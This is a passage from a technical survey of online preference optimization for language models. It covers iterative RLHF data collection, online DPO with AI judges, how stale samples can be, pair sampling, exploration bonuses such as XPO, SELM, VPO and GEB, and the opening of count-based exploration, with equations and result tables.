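| Starting model, usually the best of 16 samples | 52,000 | 70% |
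| Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

The falling accuracy on held-out comparisons suggests that better responses are harder to tell apart. New labels may therefore become harder to predict as the policy improves, even though they cover responses that matter more.

To check that the gains did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the starting model, and the other was an even mixture of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. However, a third of the mixture was best-of-16 data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better.

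Bai et al. (2022) worried that RLHF would make the policy's responses less varied, and therefore the new data too. They partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. This adds variety without changing the training objective, but only among responses that at least one snapshot produces.

### Labels from another language model

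Human labelling is too slow to supply a new batch of comparisons at every update. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model as the judge instead. Their policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of Google's model, and the judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest. At each step, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt in a batch of 128. The judge compared them in both orders to cancel any bias towards one position, and an ordinary DPO update followed. The policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or about 256,000 comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who made 22,000 comparisons in five weeks, would have needed more than a year to make that many.

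Guo and colleagues applied the same loop to IPO and to SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap between winner and loser once it reaches a set margin. Human raters then compared each online policy with its offline counterpart.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
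| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The online policies also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to favor, but online DPO still received higher marks among summaries of similar length.

These results reflect both online sampling and a change of labeler, because the offline policies learned from human labels and the online ones from the labels of a much larger model. On summaries, as judged by a third model, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36% with XS. Online training with a labeler no larger than the policy therefore did worse than offline training with human labels. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from the smaller XS beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

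In another test, Guo and colleagues compared two versions of online DPO whose preferences both came originally from PaLM 2-L. One used PaLM 2-L itself as the judge, and the other used a frozen reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's judgements of older responses. The version with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the other. This is evidence that fresh feedback helps in addition to fresh samples, although part of the gap could arise because a reward model doesn't fully reproduce its teacher's judgements even on familiar responses.

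A judge that only picks a winner doesn't show how much better the winner is. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the AI judge for scores instead and found that these agreed with human judgements more often than its pairwise choices did. People seem to be better at choosing than at scoring, judging by the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had with marks out of ten.

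### How stale can the samples be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of less frequently refreshing the copy of the model that writes the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes. Online DPO has s = 1, offline DPO never refreshes the copy, and they call anything in between semi-online.

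One set of runs used mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. The other set used requests people had sent to ChatGPT. A frozen reward model scored several responses to each request, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. Neither set used new human labels, so the comparison tests only the effect of fresh samples. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 problems and results on two benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o.

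| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Occasional refreshing gave most of the benefit. On Math500, the differences among the methods that refresh were no larger than the measurement error, even with a hundred updates between refreshes (s = 100). The clearest sign that refreshing less often hurts performance is the Arena-Hard score at s = 10, which was seven points below online DPO's. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was less than one point. Training on general requests became unstable at s = 100, but this task had only 1,000 prompts, which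 32 updates were enough to cover.

In these runs, adding a term that rewards high likelihood for the winner, a remedy for likelihood displacement in offline DPO, did not help on the mathematics task. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the winners losing little probability even without the term.

Online DPO had its own problems. On mathematics, the entropy of the policy's responses collapsed with both DPO and GRPO, and adding an entropy term did not reliably prevent it. Responses also sometimes became very short, especially if the reference policy stayed fixed. Updating the reference along with the sampler reduced this risk, but it also weakens the KL penalty, which then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original model. On general requests, responses grew longer because the reward model favored length. The researchers corrected for this by dividing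 the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

Semi-online training is attractive mainly because generating responses is slow. Between refreshes, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. The same approach has spread to reinforcement learning at the largest scale, where Lambert says the main difficulties are engineering, stability and throughput. Some systems now load new weights while the model is generating a response, so parts of a single response can come from different versions of the policy.

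### Which two responses to compare

The simplest way to collect a comparison is to draw two independent samples from the current policy. If both are about equally good, the label is close to random. Sampling n responses and comparing the best with the worst gives a clearer contrast and a better chance of including a rare response. In practice, a reward model picks the best and worst by scoring all n responses, and the top scorer may be the response whose quality it overestimates most.

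A third option is to compare a sample from the current policy with one from the reference policy. This keeps at least one familiar response in every pair, which Tang and colleagues found useful in offline data. The comparisons become less useful as training succeeds, because once the current policy wins 95% of them, a label carries at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when each policy wins half the time.

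Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the choice can affect how fast DPO converges. They define the error for a pair as the difference between its true reward gap and its implicit reward gap:

δ(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) − β·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

DPO has found the best policy when δ is zero for every pair. The paper analyzes a simplified setting in which each response has its own adjustable score, all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every update uses the exact gradient over all possible pairs. If training gives every pair the same weight, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, meaning that the bound shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The paper also gives a three-response example in which equal weighting can do no better than linear convergence.

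Their alternative gives more weight to pairs with a large reward gap. The sigmoid curve in the DPO loss is flatter for such pairs, so an error of a given size produces a weaker correction. Weighting each pair by

e^g + e^(−g) + 2,

where g is its reward gap, compensates for this. A pair with a gap of 1 then counts 1.27 times as much as a pair with no gap. The error falls to at most 0.5^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Since nobody knows the true rewards, a practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards and has a bound of 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five updates, the bounds are about 0.07 for equal weighting and 0.0000002 for the practical version.

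No real model will show a difference that large. With noisy gradients, the theorem guarantees only that the error shrinks to a level proportional to the noise. The setting also gives every response some weight from the start, so the result concerns how quickly DPO learns from the responses it sees and does not cover finding new ones.

For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it. One version exaggerates the changes made by training, and the other moves part of the way back to the reference policy. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, and only one other token is possible. The exaggerated version picks the token 62% of the time and the other version 21%, so the pair is more likely to differ where the policy has changed. The table shows win rates over the reference policy on new prompts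 from two datasets, after three rounds of training.

| Source of the pair | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy raised the win rate by 4.5 to 5 points, and the new mixture added another 1 to 2.5. On the second dataset, that extra gain is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates, so the results don't show whether people would notice a difference. Shi and colleagues treat pairs of the best and worst responses as an approximation of their reward-weighted sampler in their theory, but they did not test such pairs in these experiments.

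### Changing the candidates without a bonus

All these pairs depend on what the policy writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that such passive sampling is unlikely to find good responses to which the policy assigns low probability, and a lower bound for online DPO, covered below, makes this problem precise. Developers can address it by adding exploration bonuses or choosing pairs by uncertainty. They can also keep the DPO objective and change how candidates are generated or how winners are chosen.

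*Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. In its method, RGE-DPO, a reward model grades each answer, and the model being trained grades its own reasoning for logic, depth and checking. A weighted ranking turns the two grades into preference pairs. When two answers are about equally good, the one with better reasoning ranks higher, so training can favor reasoning that the reward model alone would not have singled out. Hu and colleagues report substantial gains on instruction-following benchmarks and competitive results on academic ones. The method steers later samples towards careful reasoning, but it can only prefer responses that the model has already sampled, and a model that grades itself may reward reasoning that only looks careful.

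*ExPO* (2025) changes how candidate responses are generated. For problems with a known answer, it gives the policy the answer and prompts it to write an explanation, which becomes the preferred response. The policy can then produce, in its own wording, a solution it would rarely have reached from the question alone. An online version, in which the updated policy writes new explanations during training, learned more efficiently and reached higher performance than one that used only the initial model's explanations. The approach is hard to apply to open-ended requests, which have no known answer.

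### What open recipes do

Despite the evidence for fresh samples, some prominent open models are still trained with offline DPO. One is Olmo 3, released in November 2025. Its DPO stage comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to the checkpoint page *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* reports that the preferred responses used to train the reasoning models came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, so none came from the policy being trained.

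The reasoning is that the model learns more from the difference between the two responses than from their overall quality. The RLHF Book slides *from research to practice* describe a version that needs no judge. It pairs a response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, uses a setup similar to Olmo 3's.

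Such pairs avoid one cause of likelihood displacement, since responses from models of very different ability are less likely to be near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues point out that data from outside the model can also expose it to behavior it would not reliably generate, while on-policy training improves behavior in situations the model already reaches. Olmo 3's training uses outside responses first and leaves on-policy sampling to the last stage, where a program can check the results.

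Other recipes generate new comparisons. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of training. In each round, the model generates new responses, a reward model or a language model scores them, and DPO, PPO or fine-tuning on the best responses updates the model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) released an open implementation of iterative DPO for mathematics that uses rule-based rewards instead of a learned judge.

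The main reason to train offline is that it takes fewer resources. Offline DPO doesn't require generating text or running a judge during training, and developers can reuse the same pairs for many experiments. By comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 8 GPUs to generate responses, in addition to the 32 that did the training.

### Preference distillation as a middle course

DP3O, the offline method in the previous section that uses a reward model's probabilities, offers a compromise. Zhang and colleagues replace DPO's target for each pair, which is a 100% preference for the winner, with

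α + (1 − α)·p,

where p is the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.8. The implicit reward gap that fits this target exactly is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. For DPO's own target, no finite gap is enough.

The benefit depends on the reward model's estimate for each pair. In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, two methods that softened every label by the same amount averaged win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%, well below DP3O's 68.0% and also below ordinary DPO's. DP3O also did worse when it took its probabilities from a DPO policy's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model.

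Iterative DPO reached only 61.8% after two rounds and needed a third to overtake DP3O. On Mistral-7B, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the computing time. It did not prevent every side effect of preference training. Mistral's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 28.1% to 23.5%, though ordinary DPO lowered it further, to 21.8%. Because DP3O trains only on recorded pairs, it can still make a response like C more likely even though no one has judged it.

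## Exploration bonuses added to the preference loss

Online DPO can learn about a response only if the policy generates it, and if a good response is rare enough, the policy may never generate it during training. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed adding nearly the same term to the DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of familiar responses so that the policy generates others for a judge to label. One version has a strong theoretical guarantee, but the gains in experiments have been small, and a later paper argues that such bonuses cancel out in their original derivation.

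### How long passive exploration can take

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a prompt with only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference policy gives the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is 8% when β is 0.05 and about one in 270,000 when β is 0.01.

When both of the responses that online DPO samples in a round are the ordinary one, the label carries no information. The two implicit rewards are equal whatever the policy is, so every policy has the same loss, and training has no reason to leave the reference. Xie and colleagues prove that for up to

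½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds, there is a constant chance, here more than one in three, that every policy so far falls short of the best one by at least 1/8 in reward minus KL penalty. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. In both cases the best policy would give the good response more than 99.9% of the time.

β affects the wait indirectly, because the proof uses a different reference policy for each value of β. With a fixed reference policy, the wait depends only on how rare the good response is. A response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 50,000 rounds to appear, on average. A smaller β matters because it makes rarer responses worth reaching. Switching entirely to that response incurs a KL penalty of β·log(100,000). At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.58, which exceeds the 0.5 gain in reward, but at β = 0.01 it is only 0.12.

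The construction is deliberately simple, with online DPO choosing between only two policies, the reference and the best one, and the proof resolves ties in favor of the reference. Gradient descent would also stay at the reference on this prompt, because a pair of identical responses has zero gradient, but in a real model, training on other prompts could make the good response more common. The proof also requires β to be below about 0.087, which narrowly excludes the popular value of 0.1, although β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO. This problem is separate from the gap between online and offline training, because online DPO fails here even though it samples on-policy.

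### Optimism

Bandit theory's standard answer is optimism, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. The gambler described earlier, who won once on machine A and lost once on machine B, never returns to B if they go by averages. An optimistic gambler instead goes by the highest payout rate that each machine's record leaves plausible. After one loss, B could still pay up to 95% of the time, at the usual 5% level. If A pays on 10 of its first 20 plays, its highest plausible rate falls to about 70%, and the gambler goes back to B. They then either make money or lower their estimate of B.

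For a language model this would require estimating the uncertainty of every response, which is extremely hard with a large neural network, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The bonus methods avoid the problem by applying optimism to the policy as a whole. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, they favor the one that implies the highest achievable reward.

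### XPO's extra term

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, draws one response in each round from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. A judge picks the better one. The next policy is the one that minimises

α·Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ) + the DPO loss on all the pairs so far,

where the ỹᵢ are the responses drawn from the reference and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the first term makes those responses less likely.

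This may look like an odd form of optimism, since it acts directly only on familiar responses. It works because of the identity behind DPO. If a policy π is the best one for a reward r, then for every response

β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where V = β·log Z is the highest value of the objective, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can reach on that prompt. The true reward of a familiar response doesn't change during training. A policy that gives the response a lower probability therefore implies a higher V, and acts as if there were something better to find.

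The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows the effect. There is one label, which marks A as better than B, and β is 1. The last column gives the V that each policy implies if the reference policy's responses have an average reward of zero.

| Policy | Probability of C | DPO loss | Average log-probability of reference responses | Implied V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.693 | −1.09 | 0 |
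| C takes over | 0.9697 | 0.010 | −3.50 | 2.41 |
| C unchanged | 0.4 | 0.010 | −2.06 | 0.97 |
| A takes over | 0.091 | 0.010 | −2.40 | 1.31 |

The last three policies fit the label equally well, and of these the bonus favors "C takes over". That policy was a failure in offline training, because nobody had judged C or ever would, but online training can test it. Since one response in each pair comes from the reference, about 59% of the next pairs will compare C with A or B, versus about 6% if the current policy wrote both responses. If the judge then prefers A to C, that label adds 3.2 to the DPO loss of "C takes over" and only 0.07 to that of "A takes over". The bonus favors "C takes over" by just 1.1α for each reference response, so with a small α the label's effect on the loss outweighs the bonus.

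Sampling from the reference policy also matters for the theory. Xie and colleagues state that the algorithm can fail to explore if it draws both responses from the current policy and β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

In the two-response problem, XPO needs only one uninformative round. After it, the reference and the best policy have the same DPO loss, and the bonus favors the one that gives the ordinary response less probability. That problem has only one alternative to try, whereas a real prompt has an enormous number of unfamiliar responses, nearly all of them gibberish. The bonus doesn't distinguish the promising ones from the rest, so XPO relies on the DPO loss and the network's generalization to keep the probability taken from ordinary responses on sensible text.

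### Coverability and the guarantee

The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on a quantity called coverability. For a set Π of policies that training could produce, and a single prompt, it is

C_cov = min over μ of max over y and π in Π of π(y)/μ(y),

where μ can be any distribution over responses. Coverage, as defined earlier, measures how well the reference policy's samples represent other policies. Coverability measures how well the best possible source of samples could represent them. In the two-response problem, a source that produces each response half the time has no ratio above 2, so coverability is at most 2 for every β. The corresponding figure for the reference is about 270,000 at β = 0.01.

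Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, XPO finds a policy within Δ of the best after roughly

C_cov · log|Π| / Δ²

comparisons, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the range of the rewards. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons, but the exponential dependence on 1/β is gone.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that Π includes the best policy. It also assumes a limit on how far any policy in Π can raise or lower the probability of a response relative to the reference. Otherwise, the bonus could improve without limit as the probability of a familiar response approached zero. The value of α that the theorem requires depends on C_cov, which nobody can calculate for a language model.

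Coverability can also be large. If Π contained a separate policy devoted to each possible response, C_cov would equal the number of responses, or about 10^113 in the story-continuation task. The guarantee is useful only if the policies overlap a lot.

XPO is also hard to compute, because each round requires finding the exact minimum of its loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse as β shrinks. Their theorem covers only the number of comparisons, not the work of finding the minimum, so it is compatible with Foster and colleagues' later result that exploration can reduce the feedback needed but still requires many samples when coverage is poor.

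### The same term from a reward model: SELM and VPO

The other two groups began with the reward model. If optimism means believing in the highest achievable value, the natural step is to fit a reward r to the labels while also pushing up its V:

minimise (preference loss of r) − α·V(r).

This fails as it stands because adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves the preference loss unchanged and raises V by 100. Adding a larger constant raises V further, so the objective has no minimum, and raising every reward equally doesn't help identify which response to try.

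Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, remove the ambiguity by measuring reward relative to the reference policy's responses. In their method, SELM, the bonus is

max over π of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − E_ref[r],

where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. Replacing r with β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z cancels log Z and leaves

−β·E_ref[log(π/π_ref)] = β·KL(π_ref‖π).

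The exploration bonus uses KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the policies in the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). The bonus is therefore large when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference model often generates. Because π_ref is fixed during training, maximising the bonus means minimising E_ref[log π]. The final loss is the DPO loss plus αβ·E_ref[log π], which is XPO's term with a different scale.

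Cen and colleagues' method, VPO, fixes the level of the reward by requiring it to average zero over responses from a chosen calibration policy, π_cal. The same algebra then gives the DPO loss plus αβ·E_cal[log π]. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, VPO and SELM have the same loss.

The theory behind these two methods is weaker than XPO's. Cen and colleagues analyse VPO for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The total shortfall of their policies over T rounds grows only with the square root of T, but the bound includes a factor of exp(C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million, so the bound doesn't show that VPO avoids the exponential wait. For SELM, Zhang and colleagues use Xie and colleagues' proof technique, but the algorithm they analyse is closer to XPO than to the one they tested.

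### What the bonuses gained

All three groups added their bonus to three rounds of iterative DPO and compared the result with DPO alone. For SELM, Zhang and colleagues divided the 61,000 preference pairs of the UltraFeedback dataset among the rounds. The policy generated one new response to each prompt, a small reward model ranked it against the dataset's two responses, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. Cen and colleagues used a similar setup and took their DPO baseline from the SELM experiments. Xie and colleagues used different prompts and formed pairs from the policy's own responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

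| Starting model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | SELM | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | VPO | 22.5% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 30.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 31.1% | 33.5% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | DPO | 23.3% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | XPO | 22.1% | 24.7% | 29.4% |

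SELM and XPO finished 1.5 to 2.1 points ahead of DPO, and VPO finished level with it. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so all of these differences could be due to chance. SELM and XPO did best in the last round, which would be expected if exploration hurts results at first and improves them later. VPO led in the first round but then lost its lead. Zhang and colleagues tuned the DPO baseline by grid search and used the same settings for SELM, which makes their comparison fairer than most.

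XPO also scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, 27.2 to 24.9. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0% with the bonus but fell to 72.9% without it. Another model was trained on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses, whereas XPO generated two. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

The XPO run tested the theory only loosely. Both responses came from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues had warned against, and β was 0.1. They also applied the bonus to the responses in the preference pairs instead of to separate samples from the reference. The weight α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the third round, which had the best result, had no bonus. That round could still have benefited from earlier exploration, but the experiment can't distinguish such a benefit from chance. The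 conference version, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), leaves the experiment out of the main text and describes its focus as purely theoretical.

Cen and colleagues also tested the bonus in a bandit with ten responses, averaging the results over 50 runs. With a well-chosen α, the learner lost slightly more reward during the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger model as the judge. A stronger bonus made the win rate fluctuate more during training, but the final policy was better than online DPO's. α still has to be chosen by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM behaved like ordinary DPO when α was very small and lost its advantage when α was large.

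### Pessimism: the same term with its sign reversed

If no new labels will arrive, optimism is dangerous, because nobody will find out that C is bad. The offline form of VPO therefore reverses the sign, so that the loss becomes

the DPO loss − αβ·E_cal[log π].

This keeps the calibration policy's responses likely. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does best under the least favorable reward, when rewards are penalized for fitting the labels badly. In the three-response example, with the reference as the calibration policy, "C unchanged" scores best on this term among all policies that make A a hundred times as likely as B.

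The KL penalty in HyPO, described earlier, takes the divergence in the opposite direction and is nearly the same for "C takes over" and "A takes over". Offline VPO penalizes the takeover by C much more than the takeover by A (2.41 versus 1.31), and it needs only samples from the reference policy.

Developers can also use the dataset's preferred responses for calibration. The extra term then rewards the model for giving those responses a high likelihood, as does the supervised fine-tuning term that Razin and colleagues found could prevent the fall in refusals. VPO justifies that practical fix as a form of pessimism. For linear rewards, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best policy's responses well.

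Cen and colleagues tested the offline version of VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with each of three wrong ones. They trained two Llama-2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL, and VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. These results support the pessimistic term better than the chat benchmarks support the optimistic one. But in a multiple-choice test, every answer worth considering already appears in the data, so being pessimistic about the rest does no harm.

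### When the bonus cancels out

Li, Oh and Li argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that earlier bonuses fail to be optimistic. They define a bonus as optimistic if it pushes up the probability of a response more strongly when past policies have rarely sampled that response. Since the full sampling history is hard to compute, they use the reference policy in its place.

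Their first result concerns a bonus equal to the best achievable value, V(r), under the usual KL penalty. Written out in full, that value is

V(r) = β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

DPO expresses the reward r as the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), so exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref. Averaging this ratio over responses sampled from π_ref gives the sum of π over all responses, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy, and training with it produces the same set of policies as training without it.

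The algebra is correct, but it covers less than the paper's introduction suggests. DPO's implicit reward drops the term β·log Z, which is V itself, so V becomes zero for every policy. If the term stays in and nothing fixes its size, the bonus can grow without limit, as described above. In both cases, V(r) alone can't favor one policy over another. SELM and VPO don't use V(r) alone, because they also fix the level of reward. SELM subtracts the reward of reference responses, and VPO requires rewards to average zero over the calibration policy. The four policies in the table then have values of 0, 2.41, 0.97 and 1.31, so the bonus does distinguish them. XPO's proof uses a different argument, which also doesn't rely on V(r) alone.

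Li, Oh and Li acknowledge in an appendix that the earlier methods remain effective in practice, which they attribute to adaptations and approximations. They object that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward isn't zero. The implementation does depart from the theory here, because the theory requires a calibration policy that doesn't depend on how training goes. But the zero average requires no approximation, because for any fixed distribution of responses, subtracting a constant from the reward makes the average zero without changing any predicted preference.

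The second result extends the criticism to other penalties. The α-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, including the usual KL divergence, the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and the Hellinger distance. (This α is unrelated to the weight of the bonus.) For members other than the usual KL, the bonus no longer vanishes, but it pushes the policy most strongly towards responses that the reference already produces often, and it is largest when the policy equals the reference. With the swapped KL divergence, the bonus becomes E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], the term that offline VPO uses for pessimism.

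This result also depends on the constant chosen to set the level of reward. Suppose rewards average zero over the reference's responses. Staying at the reference then earns zero reward and no penalty, whichever divergence defines the penalty, so the best achievable value is at least zero, and it is zero only if the reference is itself the best policy. A bonus centered in this way therefore always favors moving away from the reference. Li, Oh and Li's condition also requires the push to be stronger for rarer responses, which isn't always true of this bonus. Their argument is best read as a warning that a plausible bonus can do nothing, or the opposite of what its designer intended, if its derivation ignores the constant.

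### GEB and its results

Li, Oh and Li's General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) starts from a modified reward that also depends on the reference policy's probabilities, which offsets the pull of the penalty. After simplification, the designer can choose from a range of functions that decrease as the policy's probability for a response rises. Under the usual KL penalty, one version minimises the average of π(y|x) over reference responses, another maximises the average of 1/π(y|x), and a third uses an inverse hyperbolic tangent. The log π term in SELM and XPO also fits the framework and meets the condition. GEB therefore adds alternatives under the KL penalty, but its main theoretical contribution concerns other penalties. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also covers other penalties, but adds an explicit measure of uncertainty to the reward.

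In the main experiment, Li, Oh and Li ran every method for three rounds on two models, with the usual KL penalty and a reward model as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate over the starting model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

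Each of the older bonuses beat iterative DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. GEB beat DPO on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the three versions of GEB scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9% on the Llama model, against 25.7% for DPO, so the choice of function mattered about as much as having a bonus. A baseline that used the bare V(r) matched DPO exactly under the KL penalty, as expected from the lemma. Under the other penalties, it did worse than DPO in three of four such comparisons.

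It is less clear that exploration produced GEB's gains. Its policies wrote more responses that were improbable under the reference model, but the share of distinct four-word sequences, a rough measure of variety, was 84.2% to 84.5% for GEB and 84.2% for DPO. Li, Oh and Li also computed the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. In that form, the bonus further lowers the probability of rejected responses, which Tajwar and colleagues found helpful in itself when good responses are rare. Comparing GEB with an equally strong penalty on rejected responses that wasn't designed to encourage exploration would help separate the two effects. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, but fell when it was larger.

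A test on mathematics gives the best evidence that such a term helps with rare responses. Li, Oh and Li started with about 17,000 problems and removed 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained on the other 12,000, using a program to check solutions and pairing each correct one with an incorrect one. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

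| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on general requests, and all three versions produced similar results. The problems were harder than average for the model but not necessarily far beyond its ability, since a solution that appears once in ten attempts would usually be missing from the first two. Such a solution is still far more likely to be sampled than the one-in-270,000 response in Xie and colleagues' example.

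All these bonuses use the reference policy, or the responses in the current pairs, to judge what is familiar. This becomes less accurate as training goes on. A response that was rare under the reference policy may have appeared in hundreds of comparisons by the third round, and more labels for it would add little. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a similar objection and calculates its bonus from the comparisons already collected, so that the bonus is largest where there are few of them.

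## Using counts and uncertainty estimates to decide what to try

The bonuses in the previous section mostly use the reference policy to judge what is familiar. Other methods track what training has already tried, or estimate how uncertain a response's reward is. Some add this estimate to the training objective so that the policy writes more unfamiliar responses. Others use it to choose which of the policy's responses a rater should compare. Combining this selection with constant updating has produced the largest reported reduction in labels. A team at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, although its raters were simulated.

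### From counts to pseudo-counts

Suppose a slot machine pays on half its plays. A gambler's average after N plays typically differs from the true rate by about 0.5/√N, which is 16 percentage points after 10 plays, 5 after 100 and 1.6 after 1,000. A count-based bonus is a multiple of 1/√N added to each machine's average, so it halves each time the number of plays quadruples.

Exact counts are of little use for language models because almost every response is new. Changing a single comma creates a new response with its own count. A useful count also has to include similar responses, and researchers call this estimate a pseudo-count.

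### COPO's confidence bound

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces count-based online preference optimization (COPO), which adds a pseudo-count to online DPO. The first author is Chenjia Bai, not the Yuntao Bai of the Anthropic study.

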